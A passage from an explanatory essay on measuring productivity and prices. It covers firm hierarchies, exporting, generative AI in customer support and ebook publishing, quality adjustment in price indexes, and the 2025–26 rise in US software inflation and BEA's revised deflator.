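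Those figures are inconsistent. If revenue productivity is quantity productivity times price, it should have fallen to 0.47 × 1.35 = 0.63 of its earlier level. The pullover maker is therefore a better example of how a firm reorganizes than of how much its productivity changes. The figures for a maker of woven fabrics that also dropped a layer are more consistent. Its quantity productivity fell by 11% and its price rose by 13.8%, which implies that revenue productivity rose by 1.3%, close to the 1.7% that the economists report.

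The economists also used the end of the quotas as a second check for reverse causation. European governments had set the quotas decades earlier, so a firm's exposure to their removal had little to do with how efficient it was in 2000. The economists used this exposure to predict which firms would reorganize, and found that dropping a layer reduced quantity productivity by about 14%. The estimated 2.6% rise in revenue productivity was not statistically significant.

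This larger estimate comes from only 554 observations in one industry, and Chinese competition may have lowered productivity in other ways. A factory that loses half its orders probably can't sell half its looms right away, so its output per unit of capital drops even if its management stays the same. The method would attribute that drop to the missing layer.

### How far the result goes

Caliendo and colleagues also estimated how much of the change in firms' quantity productivity came from reorganization. In firms that added layers, quantity productivity rose by 6.6% on average, and the new layers accounted for about 6 percentage points of that. In firms that dropped layers, it fell by only 1.9%. Reorganizing alone would have lowered it by about 6%, so other improvements must have offset most of the loss.

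Results varied widely around these averages. In a tenth of the cases where firms added layers, quantity productivity fell by 38% or more, and in another tenth it at least roughly doubled. The economists also applied one overall estimate of the effect of reorganization to every firm, rather than measuring it separately for each. Their calculation leaves out firms that did not reorganize, so it does not measure how much reorganization contributed to Portugal's economic growth.

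As in the American plant data, each price is revenue divided by quantity, so errors in reported quantities could produce the same pattern as a real reorganization. A change in what the firm made could too, because the study combined products into broad groups. A clothing company that switched from coats to T-shirts might seem to have become better at making clothes and cut its prices.

The count of layers is also approximate because it is based on job categories, not on who reports to whom. The pullover maker moved one finance clerk from a semi-skilled to a skilled category, and that alone put the clerk in a higher layer.

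### Exporters

Prices had caused the same difficulty in studies of exporting. Economists expected factories to become more efficient when they began to export, because they could learn from foreign buyers and had more reason to invest in new equipment. Most studies found no improvement. In *Exporting and Plant-Level Efficiency Gains*, Garcia-Marin and Voigtländer (2019) show that efficiency did improve, but that the gains did not appear in revenue productivity.

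Records from Chilean factories between 1996 and 2007 include the quantity, revenue and input costs of each product, so marginal cost can be calculated by dividing each price by an estimated markup. In the first three years after a factory began to export a product, its marginal cost fell by 15–25%. The price fell by about as much, so the markup and revenue productivity hardly changed. Factories in Colombia and Mexico showed the same pattern.

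The markup estimates could be wrong, but Chilean factories also reported their average variable costs for each product, and these fell by a similar amount. The factories bought a lot of machinery around the time they began to export, so Garcia-Marin and Voigtländer think better technology is the most likely explanation. This may also be why revenue productivity stayed flat in Chile but fell in Portugal. A better machine can lower marginal and average cost together, whereas a new layer of management lowers marginal cost more than average cost.

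When foreign tariffs fell and established exporters expanded, their marginal costs dropped by about 20%. They passed on about three-quarters of the saving in lower prices, so revenue productivity reflected about a quarter of the improvement. New exporters cut their export prices by 19% and their domestic prices by only 8%, so they may have been keeping export prices low to win customers.

### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

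AI could change either of two terms in the staffing equation. A chatbot that tells a writer how to handle conflicting sources increases the share of problems that writers can solve. A tool that summarizes the conflict so that a manager can settle it in half the time reduces h.

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) show in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that easier access to knowledge and easier communication have opposite effects on who makes decisions. Workers learn more and ask for less help when knowledge is easier to acquire, but easier communication gives them reason to learn less and ask more. The paper's examples are nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, and ambassadors, who could once decide on war and peace but now take instructions from home.

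Cheaper knowledge also lets each manager supervise more people. If the report firm's writers can solve 90% of their problems instead of 80%, one manager can support 200 of them instead of 100. Easier communication could raise or lower that number. Halving h to 0.025 would also let one manager support 200 writers if they still solved 80% of their problems. But if the firm then hired cheaper writers who could solve only 50%, the manager could support just 80.

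To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries in 2006. Plant managers had more freedom to hire, invest and launch products where the firm used software that combined its orders, stocks and finances in one system. Production workers had more say over their work where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, and plant managers there supervised more people directly. Internal data networks were associated with less freedom for plant managers but had no clear effect on how many people each manager supervised, which is consistent with the theory.

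Firms choose their own software, so these correlations could have other causes. To test this for the business software, the economists used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, is based, because firms nearby were more likely to adopt such systems. The results also suggested that the software gave plant managers more freedom.

The number of computers per worker showed no clear relationship with plant managers' freedom, probably because computers make it easier both to get knowledge and to communicate, and the two have offsetting effects. A study that records only whether a firm uses AI could miss offsetting effects in the same way.

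The survey did not cover layers, prices or productivity. All the table's entries are predictions about these outcomes, made by applying the theory of hierarchies to AI.

| | AI makes knowledge cheaper | AI makes communication cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, if the firm stays the same size | Probably fewer | Could go either way |
| Layers, if lower costs make the firm grow | Could go either way | Could go either way |
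| Cost and price | Fall | Fall |
| Quantity productivity | Rises | Rises |
| Revenue productivity | Falls just after the firm adds a layer, rises if the firm widens its markup, otherwise little change | The same |

The Portuguese estimates do not show what happens when AI makes a management layer unnecessary. Portuguese firms usually dropped layers because they were shrinking, and their quantity productivity fell. Suppose the report firm has 200 writers and two middle managers, and a free AI tool teaches the writers to solve 90% of their problems. The middle managers have nothing left to do, so the firm can remove their layer and save $240,000 a year. Its quantity productivity rises because it produces the same output with fewer people.

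If the savings let the firm cut its price and grow, it may later need a middle layer again. Its revenue productivity could then drop while AI was helping it expand, and a study that compared firms by revenue might count the tool as a failure.

### AI as worker or adviser

AI can also take a place in the hierarchy itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models AI as a supply of agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do production work or solve problems for others, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. Computing power is plentiful in the model, so human time is the constraint on firms.

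The effects of an autonomous AI agent depend on how much it knows. If it knows only as much as an ordinary worker, firms use it for routine work, and some human workers move up to solving problems. The best human experts switch to supervising AI, so the remaining workers have to ask people who know less. Those workers become less productive even though the economy's total output rises. If AI knows as much as a human expert, it also answers questions, and some of the human experts move down to routine work. Easier communication always moves people towards routine work in this theory, because the best experts can then supervise larger teams.

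AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, since some computing power stays idle.

The main version of the model limits firms to at most two levels and fixes a single price for all output, so it cannot predict how many layers of management firms will have or how AI will affect prices and revenue productivity.

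It also assumes that anyone who knows more can solve every problem that a less knowledgeable person can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and splits each problem into two parts that require different kinds of knowledge. AI might be better at the statistics in a market research report, for example, and a human writer better at judging what the client needs. Neither can replace the other completely, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. If the report firm could finish reports that it used to abandon, its quantity productivity would rise even if it needed as many managers as before.

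Some early evidence fits the predictions for autonomous AI with the knowledge of an ordinary worker. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said that AI had taken over document review and given junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. They also cite Beane and Anthony (2024), who found that junior analysts at investment banks were losing contact with senior partners as AI took over work they used to do together. Berger and colleagues (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, American employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. But interest rates were also rising then, which may have affected junior and senior hiring differently.

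## When better knowledge goes into better products

In case C, the report firm's writers use the time AI saves to write better reports rather than more of them, so quantity productivity stays flat. If the improvements took more time than AI saved, quantity productivity would fall, even though the firm had learned to make a better product.

### Units times quality

The remedy is to count each unit according to how good it is:

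quality-adjusted productivity = units × quality ÷ inputs

Quality here means how much customers value the new product relative to the old one. If they value one new report as much as 1.25 old ones, quality is 1.25, and each worker in case C produces the equivalent of 10,000 × 1.25 ÷ 100 = 125 old reports, a gain of 25%, the same as in case A.

Now suppose the writers add interviews to every report. Each writer's output falls by 20%, from 100 reports a year to 80, but customers value a report with interviews as much as 1.5 old ones and pay $1,500 for it. Quality-adjusted productivity rises by 20%, because 80 × 1.5 = 120. Revenue per worker also rises by 20%, from $100,000 to $120,000, so revenue productivity measures the gain correctly, while quantity productivity shows a decline. In the earlier examples, quantity productivity was the better measure because the product stayed the same and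 its price fell.

Putting a number on quality is the hard part. A price premium can provide that number if the premium reflects only quality. Researchers can also count faults or ask experts to grade the work, but a grade can't be used directly in the formula, because a service that moves from four stars to five has not necessarily become 25% more valuable.

### Egyptian rugs and Indian cloth

Egyptian rug makers went through a change similar to that of the writers who added interviews. In *Exporting and Firm Performance*, Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017) gave randomly selected rug makers access to foreign buyers and measured the quality of their rugs directly. Compared with the control group, the exporters' quality improved greatly and their profits were 16–26% higher, but their output per hour fell. A researcher who counted only rugs and hours worked would have concluded that exporting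 had made them worse at making rugs.

Two tests indicate that the exporters got better at making rugs, and did not just switch to rugs that take longer to weave because foreign buyers paid good margins for them. The economists first compared rugs with the same specifications and found that the exporters had both higher productivity and higher quality. They then asked both groups to weave an identical rug for the domestic market with the same materials and equipment. The exporters' rugs were better and took no longer to make.

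That second test is worth copying because surveys of working firms mix the effects of a producer's skill with those of the orders it happens to receive, and even a careful list of product characteristics may leave something out. In a similar test of AI, researchers would give market research firms with and without the tool the same brief and sources, record their hours, and have clients grade the reports without knowing who wrote them.

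Companies can sometimes improve quality without reducing output. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, describes an experiment in which better management improved both quality and efficiency at makers of woven cotton fabric near Mumbai. The economists paid the consulting firm Accenture to advise 17 companies that ran 20 plants between them. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant. They stayed four more months at a randomly chosen group of plants to help introduce routines for quality control, inventory, planning and running the factory floor.

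Productivity at the plants that got the full program rose by 17% in the first year, because quality and efficiency improved and inventories shrank. Within three years, the firms running those plants had opened more. In their first draft in 2010, Bloom and colleagues put the productivity gain at 15% and reported that the companies did not change their staffing levels, investment schedules or product mix during the experiment.

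Quality and output can rise together here because better quality means fewer flaws in the same cloth. Suppose a mill throws away 10% of the cloth it weaves, and better routines cut that to 5%. For every 100 meters woven, it can then sell 95 instead of 90, or 5.6% more, from the same yarn and labor. A count of saleable cloth includes this improvement, but it would not include a switch to a finer weave that took more time per meter.

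The 17% figure does not predict results at well-run factories, because most of the plants had lacked basic procedures that comparable firms in Europe, Japan and the United States had used for decades. Only 17 of the 66 companies that Accenture approached agreed to take part, but this does not undermine the comparison between plants, because all of their owners had volunteered.

### AI in customer support

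In customer support, a version of the quality formula is easy to calculate. Call centers usually track how long chats take, what share end with the problem solved and how satisfied customers are. Multiplying chats per hour by the share solved gives the number of problems an agent resolves per hour. At a large American software company, agents handled 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or 2.4 × 0.82 = 1.97 problems an hour.

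The company then gave its agents an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested replies during chats. It introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) uses data on 5,172 agents to compare those who had the tool with those who did not yet have it. On average, resolutions per hour rose by 15%, mostly because agents handled about 15% more chats per hour. The share of chats resolved rose by just 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and customers were no more likely to recommend the agents in surveys.

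Some benefits fell outside these measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers wrote more politely to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often. The averages also combine different effects on different agents. The least skilled agents improved in both speed and quality and resolved about 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

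*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better-controlled trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of 5,940 recently hired agents a tool that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats on returns, refunds and similar matters over the eight weeks before and during the trial. Those who had the tool used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so the researchers estimated the effects of access and use separately.

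| Outcome | Effect of having access | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | no clear change | no clear change |

Customers were happier with the service, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. Ni and colleagues looked for the reason in the chat logs and found that agents with the tool replied faster and led more of the conversation, while customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. Getting a refund with less effort is an improvement, but a firm that counted only solved problems would miss it. A firm that looked only at ratings might think it was solving more problems.

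Both measures are imperfect, since customers rated only about 15% of chats, and those who don't come back within three days may have given up. Both trials also tested tools that are now several generations old, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current models. The designs are still useful because both trials recorded quality as well as speed.

### When the work comes back

Among Alibaba's new agents, those in the top fifth by earlier customer ratings received lower ratings when they used the AI tool. More of their customers returned with the same problem, and more made contact again within ten minutes. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the logs show that these top performers spent more time away from a given chat when they used AI and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that had been working well.

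A small rise in repeat contacts can cancel a gain in speed. On average, 38% of Alibaba's chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. If each new contact is equally likely to lead to another, a problem takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 1.61 chats to settle. Using the tool shortens a chat by 4.1%. If it also raised the repeat rate from 38% to 40.5%, a problem would take 1.68 chats and as much total time as before. The average repeat rate did not rise in the trial. If it had, a manager who counted chats per hour would still have seen a productivity gain of about 4%, because each repeat contact would have counted as new output.

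People outside the firm often have to correct its work. Suppose the report firm's AI tool raises output from 10,000 to 12,500 reports and the price stays at $1,000, but each report now contains errors that cost the client $200 in staff time to find and correct. The report is then worth $800 to the client instead of $1,000, so quality is 0.8. Quality-adjusted productivity is 125 × 0.8 = 100 old-style reports per worker, the same as before AI. Clients spend 12,500 × $200 = $2.5 million on corrections, which equals the price of the 2,500 extra reports.

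A study of the report firm would still find a gain of 25%. The loss would appear in the clients' figures, probably in a different industry, as extra hours worked without extra output. If the clients were businesses, totals for the whole economy would include both the gain and the loss. If they were households, nobody would record the extra hours, and the false gain would remain unless the official price index treated the worse report as a price rise.

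How often this happens depends on the task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that were beyond its abilities. The software company's assistant learned from the chats of the company's best agents, who increasingly followed its suggestions even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that with fewer original answers from these agents, later versions of the assistant may be less able to deal with new problems.

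### Three times as many books

The number of new books has risen sharply while their average quality has fallen. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report that new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, as large language models spread. No surge appeared between 2020 and 2024 in official records, either in US copyright registrations or in the identification numbers that publishers obtain for their books.

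Reimers and Waldfogel ran text samples from about 48,000 books through software that detects AI writing. The software found almost no AI text before 2023 and some in more than 60% of new titles during 2025. Over six years, a book with AI text is expected to receive about 61% fewer customer ratings than a human-written one in the same category and month. The economists use the number of ratings as a stand-in for sales, which they cannot see for most books. Books with AI text also have worse sales ranks and lower star ratings, averaging 4.22 against 4.46 for human-written books.

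As a rough exercise, suppose human authors still release 100,000 books a month and AI accounts for the other 200,000. If an AI book counts as 0.39 of a human one, in line with the gap in ratings, releases adjusted for quality have risen by 78% instead of 200%. Even that overstates what readers gained, because they mostly buy the best books. The new titles did not improve the 200 most popular monthly releases in each category, though they did improve the books ranked below them.

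Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the benefit to readers as consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. In the May 2026 version of their paper, AI books raised consumer surplus by less than 1% in 2023 and by about 7% in 2025. Their first version, from January, had put the eventual gain at a quarter to a half. The January figure was for the long run, so the two are not strictly comparable. The January version also had no AI detection and could not separate AI books from the rest. In the latest abstract, they describe the gain as modest.

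Part of the gap in ratings arose because inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had attracted few readers, were more likely to use AI. When the economists compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

Authors who were active before the surge now release more books, and their output of books written without AI has held steady, so there is little sign that AI has driven them out. They may still be earning less per book. Another study, of self-published fiction, found that AI books had diluted sales, according to a summary by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The growth in releases came largely from titles with more than a quarter of their text from AI.

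### Inferring quality from sales

Most researchers have no rug inspectors or chat logs, so they infer quality from what people buy. If two products cost the same and one sells more, the usual assumption is that buyers think it is better. A standard formula, which Reimers and Waldfogel start from, is

δ = ln(share of potential customers who buy the product) − ln(share who buy nothing)

where δ is the product's average appeal to customers at its current price. If 20% of potential customers buy report X, 10% buy report Y, 20% buy other reports and the remaining half buy nothing, X scores ln(0.20/0.50) = −0.92 and Y scores ln(0.10/0.50) = −1.61. When prices differ, the researcher estimates how much a higher price puts buyers off and adds that back. A product that sells well despite a high price then gets a high quality score.

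The demand curve from the earlier examples, Q = D·P^(−σ), works in a similar way. Suppose the report firm's reports become 25% better, still cost $1,000 and still take as long to write. Case C held sales fixed, but customers would normally respond. To them, the improvement is equivalent to a 20% price cut. With an elasticity of 4 they want 2.44 times as much report as before, and since each copy now provides 1.25 times as much, they buy 2.44 ÷ 1.25 = 1.95 times as many copies. A researcher who sees sales grow by a factor of 1.95 at an unchanged price can work backwards:

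quality = 1.95^(1/(σ−1)) = 1.95^(1/3) = 1.25

If a firm's reports had only become more fashionable, its records would be the same, as in the earlier example of a rise in demand, and the formula would still show a 25% improvement in quality. That figure is not evidence that the firm knows more than it did, since advertising or a better position in search results could have the same effect. Some economists would still accept it as a measure of quality, because they consider a product better if people want it more.

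The estimated quality gain also depends heavily on the elasticity. If the researcher used an elasticity of 6 instead of 4, the same sales would imply a gain of only 14%, while an elasticity of 2.5 would imply 56%.

Market power can also be mistaken for better quality. Suppose the report firm's clients have built their own systems around its data and can no longer switch to a rival. The firm raises its price by 25% without improving its reports, and loses no sales. The clients are worse off, but someone who still assumed an elasticity of 4 would calculate that quality had risen by 35%, the improvement normally needed to keep sales level after such a price increase.

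Studies can guard against these mistakes by checking sales against a measure that doesn't depend on them, such as faults, repeat contacts or blind grading. Reimers and Waldfogel have star ratings for this, though only from people who chose the book. They defined quality as "whatever induces people to buy books" in the May version of their paper, and have since replaced "Quality" in the title with "Usage".

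## How price indexes record, or miss, better products

In case C, the report firm's better reports raised real output only if the price agency judged them worth more than the old ones. Agencies make that judgment every month for thousands of products. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects most of the prices BEA uses in its deflators.

### When the old model disappears

The basic tool is the matched-model index, which follows the price of the same item over time. A price collector looks up the same brand, size and model each month, so a change in quality can't distort the comparison. When the item is no longer sold, the collector picks a replacement, and the agency has to decide how much of the price difference reflects a difference in quality.

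Suppose a computer maker sells 1,000 laptops a year at $1,000 each. The next year it replaces them with a model that has twice the memory and sells 1,000 of those at $1,080, so revenue rises by 8%. A statistical agency could treat the two laptops as the same product and record the whole 8% as inflation. It could instead impute the price change by assuming that the laptop's quality-adjusted price changed at the same rate as the prices of laptops that stayed on sale. If shops sold both models in the same month, it could treat the difference between their prices that month as the value of the extra quality.

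A hedonic index uses a regression of price on product characteristics. Suppose last year's laptop prices fit the formula

price = $800 + $12.50 × gigabytes of memory

Suppose a regression of last year's laptop prices on memory puts the price of the old laptop, which has 16 gigabytes, at $1,000 and the price of the new one, which has 32, at $1,200. The new laptop sells for $1,080, which is 10% less than its estimated price last year, so the index falls from 100 to 90. A real regression would include many more characteristics, such as processor speed and screen size.

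| Treatment of the new laptop | Price index | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| Same product as the old one | 108 | no change |
| Imputed from other laptops, whose prices rose 2% | 102 | +5.9% |
| Compared with the old one while both are on sale, old one still $1,000 | 100 | +8% |
| Compared with the old one while both are on sale, old one cut to $900 | 90 | +20% |
| Hedonic | 90 | +20% |

Every row has the same laptops, the same prices for the new model and the same revenue. Only the agency's treatment of quality, or the price of the old model, changes the result.

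A price measure that ignores quality can show inflation where there is none. Retailers and market analysts often track a product's average selling price, which can rise simply because buyers choose better versions. *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* (Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used a hedonic method to separate inflation from changes in what people buy, and found that the average price of notebook computers rose because buyers moved to better models.

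Hedonic methods work best when a few measurable features account for most of a product's value. A computer's memory is easy to measure, but there is no agreed unit for the usefulness of a market research report. A hedonic regression also omits the value of any feature left out of it, and it can count a high profit margin on a feature as part of that feature's value to customers.

### Discounts on old versions

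In the fourth row of the table, the matched-model index captures the full improvement even though nobody has measured quality. If the new laptop is 1.2 times as good and costs $1,080, few people will pay $1,000 for the old one. Shops have to cut its price to $900, where both models offer the same value for money. The index records the old laptop's price drop from $1,000 to $900, then switches to the new one without recording a price increase.

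*Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) explains that older versions of a program used to become cheaper when the company released a new one, and that the price index recorded the discount.

This mechanism fails for subscriptions, because the company updates the program for everyone and no old version remains on sale at a discount. Suppose a program costs $20 a month and gains an AI assistant. If the price stays at $20, the index doesn't change and so misses the improvement. If the price rises to $24, the index shows 20% inflation, even if customers think the assistant is worth far more than $4. The index can also understate inflation. If a company removes features and keeps charging $20, it has raised its price in real terms, but the index doesn't change.

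Barbarino and colleagues also point out that AI features cost the company money each time somebody uses them, while most subscribers pay a fixed fee. If customers send twice as many queries and the company raises its fee to cover the computing cost, customers are paying more because they are consuming more, but a matched-model index counts the whole increase as inflation.

### Software prices jump

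These problems became a practical concern for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in the winter of 2025–26. The bank aims for 2% inflation in BEA's measure of consumer prices, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. Economists watch the "core" version, which leaves out food and energy.

Prices in one small category of that index, "computer software and accessories", fell by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years, a total drop of about three-quarters. Barbarino and colleagues attribute the decline to downloads replacing discs, outsourcing to cheaper countries and competition from free programs on the web. Software prices leveled off in early 2024, then rose by about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annualized rate of 73%.

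The software category makes up only 1.2% of core PCE spending, but it added about two-thirds of a percentage point to annualized core inflation of 4.4% and accounted for more than half of the 5.5% inflation in core goods. Over a full 12 months, it added only 0.1 percentage points to core inflation, because that period included months when software prices were still falling.

Barbarino and colleagues argue in a May 2026 Federal Reserve note that part of the surge may be measurement error. They blame the shift to subscriptions, the lack of explicit quality adjustment for software, and a mismatch between the products in BEA's category and those in the price index BEA used to deflate it.

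### A $35 basket and a $750 basket

BEA took that price index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index (CPI). Software and accessories make up only 0.035% of the core CPI, but their weight in core PCE is about 34 times as large.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its weights on a survey of what households buy, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis starts from what businesses say they sell to consumers. In the 2024 household survey, the average household spent $27.52 on software, $3.48 on apps and $3.75 on portable memory, or about $35 in all. The sales businesses reported for these products came to $94.7 billion in 2017, the latest year with full detail, or roughly $750 per American household.

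The gap may arise because households forget purchases or because businesses count software that people buy for their work. Barbarino and colleagues credit the second explanation to Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs. BEA's figure also includes web hosting and similar services. A price index designed for a $35 basket was deflating a far larger and somewhat different one, so an error that would hardly affect the CPI could move the Federal Reserve's main inflation measure.

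### How much was flash drives?

The CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs, while BEA's category includes neither, even though its name contains the word "accessories". Flash drives had become much more expensive because AI data centers were buying huge amounts of storage, and the world price of flash memory chips had more than doubled in a year. This increase was unrelated to missed quality. When Barbarino and colleagues checked the 20 best-selling flash drives online, the average price had risen 69% since November. Blu-ray discs were up 10%, and blank DVDs and CDs had barely changed.

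The economists gave these four products equal weight, for an average rise of 19.5% over four months, or 71% annualized. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish the weight of accessories within the CPI category. The household survey suggests 11%, while a regression of the category's price on producer prices for software and storage suggests 30% in recent data. Using 30%, the economists attributed 21 points of the 73% rise to accessories and 52 points to software, and took 52% as the corrected figure for BEA's category.

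That correction is too large. If BEA's category contains no accessories, software should make up all of it, not 70%. On the same figures, software prices rose at an annualized rate of 52 ÷ 0.70 = 74%, so removing accessories would barely change the category's inflation rate. The subtraction lowers the total only because it treats nearly a third of the category as having no price change.

The choice of equal weights matters just as much. Suppose nearly all the accessories in the CPI sample were flash drives. If flash drives had a weight of 11%, software prices would have risen by about 14% over the four months instead of 20%. If they had a weight of 30%, they would account for the entire surge. The published data don't show which weight is right.

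The producer price index for application software gives some independent evidence because it contains no flash drives. It was rising at an annualized rate of about 30% in early 2026, its fastest since at least 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data*. So software companies seem to have raised their prices, though probably by less than 74% annualized. Some of the increase may be seasonal. Barbarino and colleagues note that producer prices for software seemed to slow going into April, as they had in 2023 and 2024.

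They also think that competition with AI for data center capacity has made consumer software more expensive to run. But producer prices for data processing and hosting have risen by only 1.9% a year since the pandemic, one percentage point faster than before. That raises costs, but by far too little to explain a jump of this size in four months.

### A correction based on AI benchmarks

Barbarino and colleagues estimated the missed quality from the improvement in AI models over the same four months. They compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 117 comparisons on tests of coding, reasoning, law, medicine and other tasks. Scores rose by an average of 39.4%. The gain was 56.5% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, 38.3% from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, and 25.3% from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro.

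Most consumer software improved by far less than 39%, so the economists assumed in their more cautious case that a quarter of the gain reached consumers. That makes software about 10% better over the four months. If its price rose by 20%, the quality-adjusted rise was 1.20 ÷ 1.10, or about 10%. This correction lowers the annualized price increase from 74% to 31%. The table gives their full range of corrections at annualized rates.

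| Assumption | Software and accessories | Core goods inflation | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | +73.1% | 5.47% | 4.38% |
| Accessories subtracted | +52.0% | 4.81% | 4.22% |
| Also count a quarter of the AI gain | +22.0% | 3.68% | 3.96% |
| Also count half of the AI gain | +1.1% | 2.73% | 3.73% |
| Prices had kept falling at the old trend | −5.3% | 2.39% | 3.65% |

Barbarino and colleagues conclude that measurement error may account for between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution to core inflation. The upper part of that range comes from the quality estimate, which is uncertain because the benchmarks are imperfect and nobody has measured what share of a benchmark gain reaches the buyer of a tax program or a video game. If software also fills the whole category, as it should, counting a quarter of the AI gain gives 31% instead of 22%. That would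 still cut the contribution to core inflation by half. The final row assumes that the entire departure from the old trend was an error, so it is a limit rather than an estimate.

Timing is a bigger problem for the quality explanation. AI models were also improving quickly in 2024 and most of 2025, when the software index was roughly flat. An index that ignores quality is too high every month, so this error would explain a sudden jump in November only if software companies began charging at about that time for improvements they had previously given away.

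The effect on measured output is modest in any case. Consumer spending is a little over two-thirds of American GDP, so this category is less than 1% of GDP. If its deflator is 10% too high, the accounts understate real GDP by less than 0.1%.

### BEA changes its deflator

The CPI category kept rising after March. In May 2026 it was 14.5% higher than a year earlier, a record increase, as Phillips (2026) reported in *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)*.

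In June, BEA announced that it would stop relying on that index alone. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes a new composite index that combines the CPI with producer prices for game publishing and for hosting and related services. BEA said it made the change to match the mix of products in the category more closely. The change only partly fixes the mismatch, because the composite still includes the CPI, which covers flash drives. It also adds no adjustment for quality.

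BEA changed its treatment of legal services and portfolio management at the same time. The old method for portfolio management had a flaw much like the one in how AI subscriptions are measured. If a manager charged a fixed 1% fee and the client's portfolio grew by 20%, the index recorded a 20% increase in the price of managing it.

Analysts expected the three changes together to lower core inflation by about 0.2 percentage points, according to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026). Axios called the changes "entirely defensible on technical grounds" but awkwardly timed, because President Trump had fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics the year before and was demanding lower interest rates. Vikas Patel of the think tank Employ America asked BEA to be more open about the revisions and examine other categories with the same problems.

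In the revised figures, released on September 30, core inflation for the year to August was 3.0%, below the 3.3% forecasters had expected. BEA did not disclose how much of the difference came from the new methods, so analysts could not tell how much inflation had really slowed (Once, 2026, *Softer inflation dims October hike odds*).

Prices for computers, peripherals and smart home assistants rose 8.5% between June and September, according to FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers* (2026). The Minneapolis Federal Reserve attributed higher prices for video and computing equipment more to AI demand than to tariffs, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). In mid-October, CBS News' *Ridiculously expensive* (2026) ranked computers, software and accessories close behind energy among the causes of the latest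 rise in inflation. Better quality adjustment would not remove an increase in the price of memory chips, because buyers actually pay it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already changed its methods for another subscription service, wireless phone plans. In July 2025 it replaced its survey of these plans with data from a secondary source and adopted a different kind of index (*Recent and upcoming methodology changes*, 2025).

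### Growth that disappears with the product

Imputation can miss improvements even when products come in distinct versions. When an item disappears without a comparable replacement, the agency often assumes that its quality-adjusted price would have changed as the surviving items' prices did. But products often disappear because a rival has introduced a much better one, while the survivors are those that no rival has yet surpassed.

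Suppose ten market research reports have equal sales. One disappears, and a new firm replaces it with one that costs the same and is 20% better. The other nine don't change. An agency that imputes the missing report's price change from those nine records no price change and no growth, although customers are better off.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019) found a way to estimate this loss in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*. If newcomers are better than the products they replace, the survivors should lose market share. With S for the survivors' share of sales and σ for the elasticity of demand,

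missing growth = ln(S before ÷ S after) ÷ (σ − 1)

In the example, σ is 4 and the nine survivors start with 90% of sales. The better report's sales are 1.2³ = 1.73 times those of each rival, so the survivors' share falls to 84%. Missing growth is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.84) ÷ 3, or 2.3%.

Aghion and colleagues applied the method to American businesses outside farming between 1983 and 2013 and found that official statistics had missed about half a percentage point of growth a year. Most of the missed growth came from hotels and restaurants, not manufacturing. The amount missed each year did not increase much after 2005, so it could not explain why productivity growth slowed then.

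The researchers had no sales records for individual products, so they used business establishments instead. This approach misses new products from existing factories. It may also exaggerate the improvement when a restaurant chain opens another branch with the same menu, although nearby customers do gain something. Like other methods that infer quality from sales, it can overstate quality when a newcomer wins customers through advertising. Assuming an elasticity of 6 instead of 4 would shrink any estimate by 40%.

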